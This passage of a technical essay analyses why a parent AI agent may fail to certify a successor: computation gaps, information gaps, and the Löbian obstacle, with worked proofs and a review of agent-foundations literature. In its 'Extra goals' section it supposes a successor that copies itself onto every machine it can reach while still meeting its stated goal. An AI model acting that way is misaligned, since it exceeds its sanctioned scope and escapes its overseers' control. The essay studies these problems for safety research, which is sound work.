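The second step assumes that you make the prediction in your own head, so Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the conclusion to prediction "without machine aid". The conclusion also applies only to play on the chessboard. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

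### The same move probabilities, a different winner

You also can't predict the moves of a player who rolls dice. To separate the two kinds of unpredictability, Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move, based on the game so far. RandomBlue draws its moves at random from these probabilities. At every turn, therefore, you have the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as you would about Deep Blue's.

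You expect to lose to Deep Blue, but you have a good chance of beating RandomBlue. In the 2008 version, the random player used Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov. Yudkowsky argued that this player would be weaker than even he was, because he would always make the best move he could see, while the random player would make it only some of the time.

A surprising move also has different implications depending on the opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move to which you gave a 1% probability, its search rated that move above all the others, so the move is probably better than you thought and your prospects have worsened. RandomBlue would make the same move only by chance, so the move is probably as bad as it looks.

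If you assign the same probabilities to Deep Blue's moves as to RandomBlue's, it is odd to expect such different results. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each conditional on the moves before it. If you would respond to both opponents in the same way, each possible game has the same probability against either one. Since a complete game determines who won, your probabilities imply that Deep Blue and RandomBlue are equally likely to beat you.

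Suppose that on each of 40 moves you give a total probability of 5% to moves that would in fact lose the game. RandomBlue avoids all of them with probability 0.95⁴⁰, which is about 13%. Your probabilities imply the same 13% for Deep Blue, although you are nearly certain that it will win.

A logically omniscient agent could not hold both beliefs, because it would know that they conflict. If it also knew Deep Blue's code, it would give probability 1 to the move the code produces, so RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. You can hold both beliefs because you have never multiplied out your probabilities over all possible games, which nobody has the computing power to do.

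Not every hard-to-predict process works like this. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) contrasts Kasparov with a ball in a pinball machine. If you know the chance that the ball goes left or right at each bounce, you can calculate that it will end up in the bottom hole without considering anyone's goals. To predict that Kasparov will win, you also need to know that he is trying to win.

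A parent can't judge a successor by combining guesses about its individual actions, so it has to reason about the outcome in some other way. If an action looks dangerous to the parent, the successor may have made a mistake, or it may have a good reason that the parent has missed, and the parent's probabilities for the actions are the same in both cases.

### Testing for a computation gap

To test for a computation gap, the parent fixes the successor's inputs and looks for a calculation that is certain to end and would settle the claim. If it can describe one, T already settles the claim and the parent lacks only the computation. Every bounded claim passes this test, as does any claim about what happens in a run that the parent knows will end.

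If another machine has run the successor and kept a trace, a record of the machine's state after every step, the parent can check the trace instead of producing it. Checking takes roughly as many steps as the run, but the parent can check the transitions between states in any order and divide them among many computers, whereas the run had to perform them in sequence.

A trace doesn't help with a claim about a run that never ends, such as the run of the successor that searches for contradictions, because no finite trace covers the steps still to come. If the parent can neither describe a calculation certain to settle its claim nor show that the claim is independent, the cause of its failure to verify the claim remains unknown, as with the successor that searches for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture.

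A clever enough parent can sometimes avoid the computation gap by finding a shortcut. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that starts on heads and turns over once a minute. We know which side it will show after a hundred minutes without imagining a hundred turns. But no shortcut works for every program. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965 by a diagonal argument.

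Let f(n) be the number of steps the parent can use to make a prediction when the successor's input is n symbols long. We build a successor D that answers only yes or no. Given an input x of length n, D treats x as the code of a program and runs that program on x itself for up to f(n) steps. If the program answers yes within that limit, D answers no. Otherwise, D answers yes.

Suppose the parent has a prediction program P that always finishes within f(n) steps and correctly gives D's answer for every input. When the input is P's own code, D runs P on it, P finishes in time, and D gives the opposite answer. So P is wrong about D for this input, which contradicts the assumption. This applies to every P, so no program that always finishes within f(n) steps predicts D correctly for all inputs.

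D itself takes more than f(n) steps, though not many more, because it has to simulate another program and count its steps. For Turing machines with several tapes, any well-behaved time limit that grows faster than f(n) × log f(n) is enough to compute something that no program can compute in f(n) steps. A successor therefore needs only slightly more computing time than its parent to behave in ways the parent cannot predict.

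D finishes on every input, so none of its answers is independent of T. A parent with D's computing budget could learn those answers by running D.

The theorem concerns all inputs together, so it explains little about any particular failed certification. A parent could store the right answer for any single input in a table. A long run also doesn't always make a successor hard to predict. A successor that counts to 10³⁰ and then writes 2 and 6 into the registers would run for far longer than the parent has, but the parent can prove in a few lines what the successor will write.

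### A proof too long to write out

Weaver describes a computation gap in which the parent appears to know the answer already. His machine may act only on what it has proved, and it needs to prove a sentence A. It finds a short proof that T proves A, and it has a program that provably writes out the proof of A. But that proof is so long that the machine can never finish running the program. Weaver calls this a problem of reflective trust, because the machine can't rely on the result of its own future reasoning without carrying it out.

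The machine lacks only computation, since running the program to the end would give it a proof of A from T's existing axioms. Weaver also suggests avoiding this work by changing the machine's rule so that a proof of "T proves A" permits whatever a proof of A permits. The machine would then rely on T being right about A.

If A is a bounded claim, a finite calculation can check it, so the machine only has to assume that T is consistent to get from "T proves A" to A. With Con(T) as an extra axiom, the proof is short.

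Although a new axiom supplied the missing certificate, the claim was not independent of T, because T already proved A. A stronger theory can shorten a long proof as well as make an unprovable sentence provable, so a new axiom's helping is not evidence of independence. The parent should ask whether it could, in principle, have obtained the certificate without the axiom.

### The objection that anyone could run Deep Blue by hand

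A reader commenting on Arbital's entry about Vinge's principle objects that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's computations with pencil and paper and so predict its exact moves. The reader concludes that we may differ from Deep Blue only in speed.

The commenter is right about prediction. Deep Blue's code and the position on the board determine its move, apart from accidents of timing in the hardware, so the claim that it will make a given move is a single-run claim that T can settle. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety. But if we have a program's code and inputs, exact prediction is impossible only within a limited computing budget. Anyone who uses Deep Blue to illustrate Vingean uncertainty should concede this. The example shows a computation gap and provides no evidence about independence.

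The parent would need a lot of extra time, though. An article excerpted on the website Afflictor gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million moves per second. A person who took one minute per move would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its computation, and about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes. Even a parent fast enough to keep up would have to do all of the successor's work to approve it, which removes most of the reason for building a successor.

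Vinge's 1993 essay offers a possible reply to the objection. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. If some successors differ from their parents in this stronger way, giving the parents more time might not be enough.

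For prediction, I don't think the distinction rescues the argument, because you can follow a program without understanding why it works. A clerk with the code, the inputs and enough paper could predict what a strongly superhuman program will do by carrying out its instructions one by one. The distinction matters more for judging the predicted action. A weak player who learns that Deep Blue is about to sacrifice its queen still doesn't know whether the sacrifice wins. Similarly, a parent may calculate exactly what its successor will do and still be unable to tell whether the action is safe.

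The pencil-and-paper method also assumes that the clerk has all the inputs. Chess meets this assumption because both players can see the whole board. But if a program reads a sensor the clerk cannot see, the clerk has to stop at that instruction, however much time is left.

### Testing for an information gap

Suppose a successor controls a floodgate. After the handover it will read a river gauge, which gives a number from 0 to 1,048,575, and it will open the gate if and only if the reading is above 700,000. The parent wants to prove that the gate will open tonight. It understands the code completely and has plenty of computing time, but it has no access to the gauge.

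To test for an information gap, the parent works out whether its claim would be true for each reading r that the sensor might show. If the answer depends on r, as it does here, the parent lacks information. It needs either the reading itself or a reliable fact that narrows down the possible readings, such as a report that the river is low. Learning the reading replaces r with a definite number, which turns the claim into an ordinary single-run claim, but it doesn't make T any stronger as a theory of numbers.

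If the claim is true for every reading r, the parent doesn't need to know the reading to prove it. "The gate will open if the reading is above 700,000" is a claim of this kind. The successor will still know something the parent doesn't, but that doesn't prevent the certificate. If the parent can't prove such a claim, it should look for a cause other than the missing reading.

One possible cause is the number of readings. A sensor that gives k bits has 2ᵏ possible readings, and a parent that insists on approving the successor's reply to each one in advance has to check them all. The river gauge gives 20 bits, so there are 1,048,576 replies to check. The time needed soon becomes impractical:

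| Bits | Possible readings | Time at 1,000 checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 35 years |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |

Repeated readings add up in the same way. A successor that bases its reply on two readings of the river gauge has received 40 bits, and a third reading brings the total to 60. An image of a million pixels, each black or white, is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 301,030 digits.

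For a claim that is true for every reading, these figures measure a computation gap, since more steps would complete the check. If the handover allows it, the parent could also wait for the reading and then check one case instead of 2ᵏ, so missing information can increase the computation needed. Which of the two the parent lacks depends on its claim. It needs the reading to know what the successor will do, but more steps or a better proof to know that the successor will respond properly to whatever it reads.

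A better proof may be easy to find. The floodgate code compares the reading with one threshold, so two cases, "above 700,000" and "700,000 or below", cover all 1,048,576 readings. If a successor's reply depends on every bit of its input in some complicated way, there may be no such grouping.

### Games with known perfect play

Vingean uncertainty disappears when the parent already knows the best action. Arbital makes an exception for extremely simple and sufficiently closed domains, because we already know the optimal play there and nobody can improve on it.

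Nim is a good example. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find the best move, we write the size of each heap in binary, one below the other. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. The only winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

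Anyone who knows the winning strategy for Nim can predict the move of a perfect player, even one with unlimited computing power. Extra intelligence makes no difference, because there is no better move to find. If several moves are equally good, the parent may not know which one the successor will choose, but it can list them all, just as it knows that A0 will write either 2 and 6 or 6 and 2.

The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue disappears too. A comment on *Expected Creative Surprises* imagines a Kasparov who has solved chess. If we asked him for the probability of each of his own moves, he would give 0% to every losing move, so a program that drew its moves from those probabilities would play as well as he does.

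The condition that the domain is closed is harder to meet outside games. We can learn nothing from the Nim rule about a player who can also secretly add objects to the heaps.

### Proving the outcome without predicting the actions

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the friend's turns, but he is confident that they'll arrive. He doesn't need to know where they started, only that the friend wants to get him to his flight, knows the city and can drive.

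This confidence falls short of a proof, but a successor can sometimes be proved harmless even when the parent provably lacks the budget to predict all its answers. For example, no parent with a budget of f(n) steps can predict all the answers of D, the successor from the time hierarchy argument. But if D's code contains no instruction that writes to the registers, a one-line induction proves that D never changes them.

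A successor that reads sensors can also have a provable outcome. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C although nobody can say when it will turn on the heating, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. To turn this into a small certificate, suppose that a room starts at 20°C and loses between 0 and 1 degree every minute, depending on the weather. The successor reads the temperature at the start of each minute and adds 1.5 degrees during that minute if the reading is below 20°C, and nothing otherwise. The parent wants to prove that every reading will be between 19°C and 21.5°C.

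The first reading is 20. Suppose that some later reading is also within the range:

- If it is 20 or more, the heating stays off and the room loses at most 1 degree, so the next reading is between 19 and 21.5.
- If it is below 20, the room gains 1.5 degrees and loses at most 1, so the next reading is between 19.5 and 21.5.

By induction, every reading is within the range. If we measure in tenths of a degree, all the quantities in the code are whole numbers and PA can carry out the proof. The parent has reasoned only about "any reading within the range", as the Vingean principle requires, without predicting any individual decision to switch the heating on or off. The proof covers every possible sequence of weather.

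The proof uses one fact about the world, that the room never loses more than 1 degree per minute. If someone leaves a window open in January, the certificate no longer applies. The parent cannot get this limit on heat loss from T, so it has to know something about the building, though much less than it would need to forecast the weather minute by minute.

Whether the parent can verify its successor therefore depends more on which claim it tries to prove than on whether it can predict the successor's actions. If Deep Blue chose every move from a list of legal moves, its programmers could have proved, without predicting any of its games, that it would never make an illegal one. They could not have proved that it would win every game against Kasparov. The proof would have had to cover every reply he might make, and the claim was false, since he scored 2.5 points against Deep Blue in their 1997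 match.

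## Which of the two produces the Löbian obstacle

The Löbian obstacle arises when a parent agent A1 tries to prove that its successor A0, which acts only on proofs in T, is safe. The natural proof needs a step that T cannot prove, even though A1 can read A0's code and accepts the same axioms. The step fails because of independence, but Vingean uncertainty is often the reason A1 needs it.

### The step that fails

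A1 wants to prove in T that every action A0 performs is safe. The obvious argument has three lines:

1. For every action b, if A0 performs b, then T proves Safe(b).
2. For every action b, if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. Therefore, for every action b, if A0 performs b, then Safe(b).

Line 1 is the rule that A0 follows, which T can prove from A0's code. Line 2, the trust step, is the soundness schema for sentences of the form Safe(b). Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by elementary logic.

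*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the same wish informally. A parent would like to reason that its successor thinks much as it does, and that because its own reasoning is sound, the successor's is too. Löb's theorem (Löb, 1955) shows why this reasoning fails.

**Löb's theorem.** If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

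Write □φ for "T proves φ". The proof relies on three properties of T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Axiom K: T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- Axiom 4: T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

It also needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Gödel's coding allows a sentence to refer to its own provability, much as the recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own code. Suppose now that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines:

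1. L → (□L → φ), from the choice of L
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by axiom K
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by axiom K again
5. □L → □□L, by axiom 4
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5
7. □φ → φ, by assumption
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7
9. L, from line 8 and the choice of L
10. □L, by necessitation
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10

The first six lines hold for any φ. Line 7 uses the assumption, and by line 11 T has proved φ. If φ is 0 ≠ 0, the theorem implies that a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 ≠ 0, which is Gödel's second theorem.

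*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a plain-language guide to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, gives essentially this proof but blurs two points. It justifies both necessitation and line 5 by saying that T can prove the things it knows. Necessitation applies only when T has a proof of φ, whereas axiom 4 is a conditional that T proves for every φ, provable or not. The guide also paraphrases the theorem as saying that T can trust a proof of φ only if φ is true, but the truth of φ isn't enough. If T is consistent, Con(T) is true, but T does not prove "if T proves Con(T), then Con(T)", because otherwise, by Löb's theorem, it would prove Con(T).

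To see the effect on A1, let b be the action of writing 3 and 5 into the registers. T proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so b misses the goal. The sentence Safe(b), "if A0 performs b, then either G or the default holds", is therefore true only if A0 never performs b. For b, the trust step becomes "if T proves that A0 never performs b, then A0 never performs b". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T proves that A0 never performs b.

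A1 can therefore trust A0's proofs about an action only where it does not need to rely on them. Demski connects this to prediction in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop. If a theory proves its own soundness for some class of sentences, it proves every sentence in the class, so it seems impossible for a parent to trust its successor's safety proofs without predicting the particular action.

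### The same gap in a different agent

The obstacle does not depend on the details of A0. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) derive it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* for an agent that has a fallback action for every observation and a suggester, a clever component that the agent does not fully trust. The suggester may propose another action, together with a proof in T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise.

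Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself into a successor of the same design. It must prove that the rewrite is at least as good as its own fallback action, and three facts would be enough:

- The expected utility of the rewrite is the expected utility of whatever the successor then does.
- If the successor only ever took its own fallback actions, the result would be at least as good as the parent's fallback.
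- Whatever the successor observes, it does at least as well as its own fallback.

The first two are assumptions about the environment. For the third, the parent can prove that the successor departs from its fallback only when it has a proof that the new action is at least as good. The parent then needs the trust step to conclude that the action is at least as good. If T proved the trust step for all these inequalities, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove the inequalities themselves. T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

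Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent reasoning in ZFC cannot rewrite itself into another agent reasoning in ZFC. I think this is too strong for their own model. The model has finitely many possible observations, and the suggester is an algorithm that always returns an answer. T can therefore prove what the suggester returns for each observation. Whenever the suggester returns a valid proof, that proof is a proof in T, so T proves the inequality. Combining the finitely many cases gives the third fact without the trust step.

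So a proof that the successor does at least as well as its fallback always exists in this model, though it may be enormous. The parent lacks a general proof, one that does not repeat all of the successor's reasoning, and the Vingean principle calls for such a proof. Soares and Fallenstein therefore reject backward induction in their research agenda, because it evaluates a smarter agent by working out what it would do in every scenario.

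### Changing one condition at a time

The obstacle appears when the parent and successor share a theory and the parent does not know what the successor will do. We can change these conditions separately to find out which one causes it.

Sharing a theory does not by itself produce the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the parent, A1, knows that A0 will write 2 and 6, and has A0's proof that this is safe. The proof is in A1's own theory, so A1 can prove that the action is safe by checking it, without using the trust step.

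Unpredictability does not produce the obstacle by itself either, because the obstacle disappears when the successor's actions are still unknown but it reasons in a weaker theory than its parent. If A1 reasons in ZFC and A0 in PA, the trust step is a theorem, since ZFC proves that PA is sound. A1 can then complete the argument in a few lines, even if A0 is a thousand times faster and A1 does not know what A0 will do. Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain of such theories, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. T₀ is ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A parent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, even if it cannot predict the successor's actions.

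Weaver describes a case in which the successor is no more capable than the parent. His machine M, which may act only on what it has proved, needs to establish a sentence A. It builds an assistant M′ that reasons in the same theory, T, and reports when it has proved A. After M′ reports a proof, M still cannot act, because the report establishes only that T proves A, and M needs A itself. The best M can do is fetch the proof from M′ and check every line, even though the outcome of the check is not in doubt. Weaver calls this the problem of naturalistic trust.

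In the Löbian obstacle, M knows which action is at stake and lacks only the proof. The obstacle can arise even if M′ is no cleverer or faster than M.

The sentence A is not independent in this example, since M′ has proved it. For this report, M lacks only a small amount of computation, which it can make up for by reading the proof. Independence becomes relevant when M tries to justify, in advance, a policy of believing whatever M′ reports. The same missing inference can therefore look like a shortage of computation for a single report and like independence for the general policy.

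Next, suppose the parent has unlimited computing time. In the original puzzle, with sum 8 and product 12, A0's search ends, so the parent can trace it and prove that the result is safe.

But if the required product is 20 instead of 12, and A0 considers only pairs of positive whole numbers, the puzzle has no solution. Seven pairs have sum 8, from 1 and 7 to 7 and 1, and none has a product above 16. T can check all seven, so it proves that there is no solution and that any write would be harmful. The certificate "every action A0 performs is safe" is then equivalent to "A0 never writes".

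If T is sound, the claim that A0 never writes a pair is independent of T. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including Safe(b) for every pair b, and A0 would eventually find one of these proofs and write the pair. T can therefore derive Con(T) from the claim, so a consistent T does not prove the claim. The claim is nevertheless true if T is consistent. If A0 did write a pair b, it would have found a proof of Safe(b), which for a wrong pair amounts to a proof that A0 never writes b. T would also prove, from the record of the run, that A0 did write b, which contradicts the first proof. Since the claim is true, a sound T cannot refute it either.

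This A0 is an ordinary puzzle solver, but an insoluble puzzle makes it search for contradictions in T, which nobody designed it to do. More computing time does not help the parent, because the search never ends and the parent can only follow it.

The last change is to the parent's rule for approving successors. A reader commenting on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes that A1 approve any successor that acts only on safety proofs in T and builds only successors with the same restriction. A1 can verify both conditions from the successor's code. It never has to conclude that the successor's actions are safe, so it doesn't need the trust step.

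The commenter already sees that no later generation could improve its logic. The rule also works only if the agent can tell which of its actions count as building a successor. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving system might one day be spread over many computers, with no single part identifiable as the agent. If such a system rents time on someone else's theorem prover, it is unclear whether the special rule applies. A mistake in T would also go unnoticed. If T were U, the theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA, A1 would approve successors that act on false theorems about which programs halt.

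*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle is not a real problem and disappears once we distinguish a formal theory from the agent's interpretation of it. A commenter replies that an agent could have such an interpretation "in its back pocket" and the same proofs would still work. I agree with the reply. A belief about T that is not among the axioms makes a difference only if it changes what the agent may do, and in that case it acts as a separate approval rule, with the same drawbacks.

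The table collects the results. "Derived above" marks the cases that rest on the arguments just given and not on a published result.

| Successor's theory | Condition | Obstacle? | Where the argument comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | The parent has the action and its proof in advance | No | Derived above |
| Weaker | The parent does not know the actions | No | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff; Fallenstein and Soares |
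| Same | The parent does not know the actions | Yes | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff; Fallenstein and Soares |
| Same | An assistant of no greater ability reports a proof but does not show it | Yes | Weaver |
| Same | The parent can compute without limit, and the successor's search ends | No | Derived above |
| Same | The parent can compute without limit, and the successor's search never ends | Yes | Derived above |
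| Same | The parent approves successors by a separate rule | Avoided, at a cost | A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*; further costs derived above |

### Three readings of the obstacle

Some writers treat the obstacle as a matter of independence alone. For example, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) correctly describes it as preventing a consistent formal system from proving its own soundness, but wrongly infers that such a system cannot fully certify a successor. A parent can do without the trust step if the successor checks the sum and product itself, or if the successor's run ends and the parent can trace it.

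*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, which studies standard logics of knowledge and belief, provides better evidence for this reading. In the logics S4 and S5, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this about itself. This is the trust step applied to every sentence. If we add sentences that can refer to themselves, the Löb conditions lead to a contradiction. The argument doesn't involve a successor, let alone a more intelligent one.

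The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for reflective agents because they build on one of these logics. But a model whose language has no self-referential sentences avoids the contradiction, so the result does not affect the usual applications to card games or auctions.

Another reading begins with unpredictability. In their 2015 MIRI abstract, Fallenstein and Soares argue that formal models of self-improvement should reflect the Vingean principle, which they say the usual framework of expected utility maximisation does not. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes this to the framework's assumption of logical omniscience, under which an agent would already know the consequences of its successor's code. Fallenstein and Soares therefore turn to agents that use formal proofs. On this account, the Löbian obstacle arises inside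 one model of Vingean reflection.

This explains why anyone would want a general proof about a successor, but it does not show that the obstacle is a kind of unpredictability. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda lists two separate technical problems. Vingean reflection concerns agents smarter than the reasoner, while the Löbian obstacle concerns agents that "use similar reasoning systems", with no mention of greater intelligence. Moser and colleagues conflate the two when they introduce the obstacle as one of the difficulties agents face with more capable successors. Weaver's assistant and the puzzle solver with no solution to find are both counterexamples.

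Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attribute the obstacle to three requirements combined. A self-modifying agent must obey the Vingean principle, it must be able to approve agents similar to itself (the tiling principle), and it must treat itself and its successors as parts of the world and reason about them as it does about everything else (the naturalistic principle).

The table largely supports this view. The obstacle disappears if the parent violates the Vingean principle and checks the actual proofs, if it gives up on tiling and hands over to a successor with a weaker theory, or if it gives up the naturalistic principle and adopts a special rule for approving successors.

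The insoluble puzzle is an exception. The parent may compute as much as it likes, so the Vingean principle does not restrict it, but the obstacle remains because the search never ends and the parent cannot finish tracing it. The Vingean principle is thus only one reason why a parent might need the trust step. When the successor's run does end, the parent could in theory trace it and do without the trust step, but the principle rules this out.

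In the Löbian obstacle, I think independence always explains why the inference fails, while the Vingean principle often explains why the parent depends on it.

### Other tiling problems, sorted by cause

#### Shrinking mathematical strength

A parent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory, but the successor must then give its own successor a theory that is weaker still. A line of agents that starts with T₇ reaches T₀ after seven handovers, and the argument stops working there. Numbering the theories with infinite ordinals does not help, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* gives the example of a parent at the first infinite level, ω, whose successor must have some finite level n and so has only n handovers left.

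The lost strength also matters in practice. If T₀ is PA and T₁ adds axioms stating PA's soundness, a parent with T₁ can prove Goodstein's theorem and so certify the successor that opens a valve during each Goodstein sequence. The parent's own successor, with only PA, can do neither. This is a problem of independence, so a faster successor still could not prove the theorem.

#### Distrust of copies and of one's own past

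Demski describes an agent that proves a difficult sentence φ and writes it in a notebook because its memory is almost full. When it needs φ again a week later, it can infer from the entry that it once proved φ, but not that φ is true. As with Weaver's assistant, T proves φ, so for this one entry the agent needs only enough computation to repeat the proof. But a general rule of trusting its notebook would require the trust step, which is unprovable.

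The agent has the same difficulty with an exact copy of itself. Suppose it faces a decision that takes a long time to compute, and sees that a copy in the same situation has already chosen an action. It can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, yet it cannot conclude that this action is safe. A commenter objects that agents should not accept such evidence too readily. If a perfectly reliable predictor told an agent which action it was about to take, the agent could infer that the action is safe and take it for that reason, however dangerous it was. Demski assumes in reply that the copy reached its decision by verifying the action itself, not by imitating another agent.

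The most extreme case is an agent that distrusts its own code. Fallenstein and Soares treat a decision not to self-modify as a choice of successor, since the agent then keeps running its present code. An agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that this code will be safe tomorrow. According to Demski, most agents of this kind would prefer to destroy themselves. The successor here has the parent's own code and no new abilities, which suggests that the obstacle comes from independence rather than Vingean uncertainty.

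#### Knowing that one of two things is true

Weaver adds a problem that he credits to Cameron Freer. A machine may prove "either A, or T proves A" without being able to prove either part. Either possibility seems to justify acting on A, since a provable sentence ought to be true, but the machine cannot use the disjunction to justify doing so.

The successor that searches for contradictions is an example. Let A be "it never pulls its lever". If T is consistent, A is true. If T is inconsistent, T proves everything, including A. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "either A, or T proves A". But A implies Con(T), so a consistent T does not prove A, and a Σ1-sound T does not prove "T proves A" either. Independence causes this problem, and no progress report from the successor would remove it.

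#### Facts the successor has yet to observe

The environment can also cause a certification to fail. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the parent needs to know the probability of each observation the successor might make to calculate the value of a rewrite. It must also know the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, for instance because someone opens the successor's case and alters its memory. If the parent's axioms include nothing about these probabilities, T cannot prove the first of the three facts in the derivation, and the argument fails before the trust step.

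The parent then doesn't know how likely the tampering is, and a proof that T is sound would not supply that information. When a proof fails in their model, the parent needs facts if the gap is in the assumptions about the environment, and a stronger theory or a different argument if the gap is in the trust step.

#### Putting things off

Some tiling problems come from too much trust. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. If the agent has the trust step, it can reason that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. It concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

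Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Neither independence nor Vingean uncertainty causes it, because the agent does find a proof. But the agent reasons in a theory that proves its own soundness and is therefore inconsistent, so the proof gives no reason to believe its conclusion. An agent that reasons in ZFC does not have the trust step, so it cannot justify waiting by this argument and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the paradox is solved in ZFC.

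#### Extra goals

A successor may also acquire aims that its parent did not have. Suppose A0 writes 2 and 6 into the registers and then copies itself onto every other machine it can reach. The goal G concerns only the two registers, so A0 achieves it. A1 can prove this, and A0 can prove the same of a successor with still more aims. After several generations, the original goal may be a small part of what the agents do.

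*Embedded Agency* notes that the results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any outcome above a threshold. A satisficer has no reason to reject these extra aims as long as the outcome stays above the threshold. Neither independence nor Vingean uncertainty causes this problem, because the parent's proof is valid and more computation or information would not change it. The parent proved a claim that left out something its designers cared about. The designers would have to state the goal more fully, and the proof of the new claim could then fail for either reason.

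## When proofs exist but are too long

The parent cannot solve the puzzle because A0's search for a proof never ends. Real successors run out of time or memory, so suppose we limit the search. The successor that looks for contradictions now checks every string of up to n symbols, pulls its lever if one of them is a proof of 0 ≠ 0 in T, and otherwise stops. Its run is finite, so the claim that it never pulls the lever is not independent of T, but even the shortest proof may be too long for the parent to write out.

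A finitistic consistency statement, written Con_T(n), is the claim that no proof in T of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Con(T) is the claim that Con_T(n) holds for every n. The sentence Con_T(n) is short even when n is huge, because n can be written in about log₂ n binary digits.

### The length of the shortest proof

The obvious proof of Con_T(n) checks every string in turn. If we write proofs in bits, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 strings to check, so this proof grows exponentially with n. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether much shorter proofs exist. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews the answer, part of which is Pudlák's own work:

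- **Lower bound (Friedman).** Suppose T is consistent, a program can recognise T's axioms in polynomial time, and T contains a weak fragment of arithmetic called S¹₂. Then every proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T.
- **Upper bound (Pudlák).** Suppose also that T has finitely many axioms and is sequential, which means roughly that it can code any finite sequence of its objects. Then T has proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is polynomial in n. The same holds for some theories with infinitely many axioms, including PA and ZF.

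The bounds are closer together if proofs may use a rule that names any object already proved to exist. The lower bound is then a constant times n/(log n)², and the upper bound for finitely axiomatised sequential theories is a constant times n.

The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. Let δ(n) be a sentence equivalent to "T has no proof of δ(n) with n or fewer symbols". If T had such a proof, T could also prove by calculation that the proof exists, which would refute δ(n). Together, the proof and the refutation would form a contradiction of at most q(n) symbols, for some polynomial q. So if T is consistent, δ(n) is true and all its proofs have more than n symbols. This reasoning can be formalized in T as a short derivation of δ(n) from Con_T(q(n)). A proof of Con_T(q(n)) must therefore have at least nearly n symbols, or δ(n) would have too short a proof. If q(n) is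 about n³, for example, ε is about 1/3.

The argument behind Pudlák's upper bound avoids the search by using a definition of truth. T cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains only such sentences. T then proves that its axioms are true under this definition and that each rule of inference leads from true sentences to true sentences. A proof of n symbols therefore cannot end in 0 ≠ 0, which is false. The argument gets longer as n grows because more complex sentences need a longer definition of truth.

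If n is a million bits (125 kilobytes), the number of strings the exhaustive proof has to deal with has 301,031 digits. If the constant in the linear upper bound were 100, Pudlák's method would need 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. The lower bound, with its constant set to 1, is only about 2,500 bits. Both constants are guesses. In *Goedel's Second*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman calls the status of the subject with hard numbers "rather unclear".

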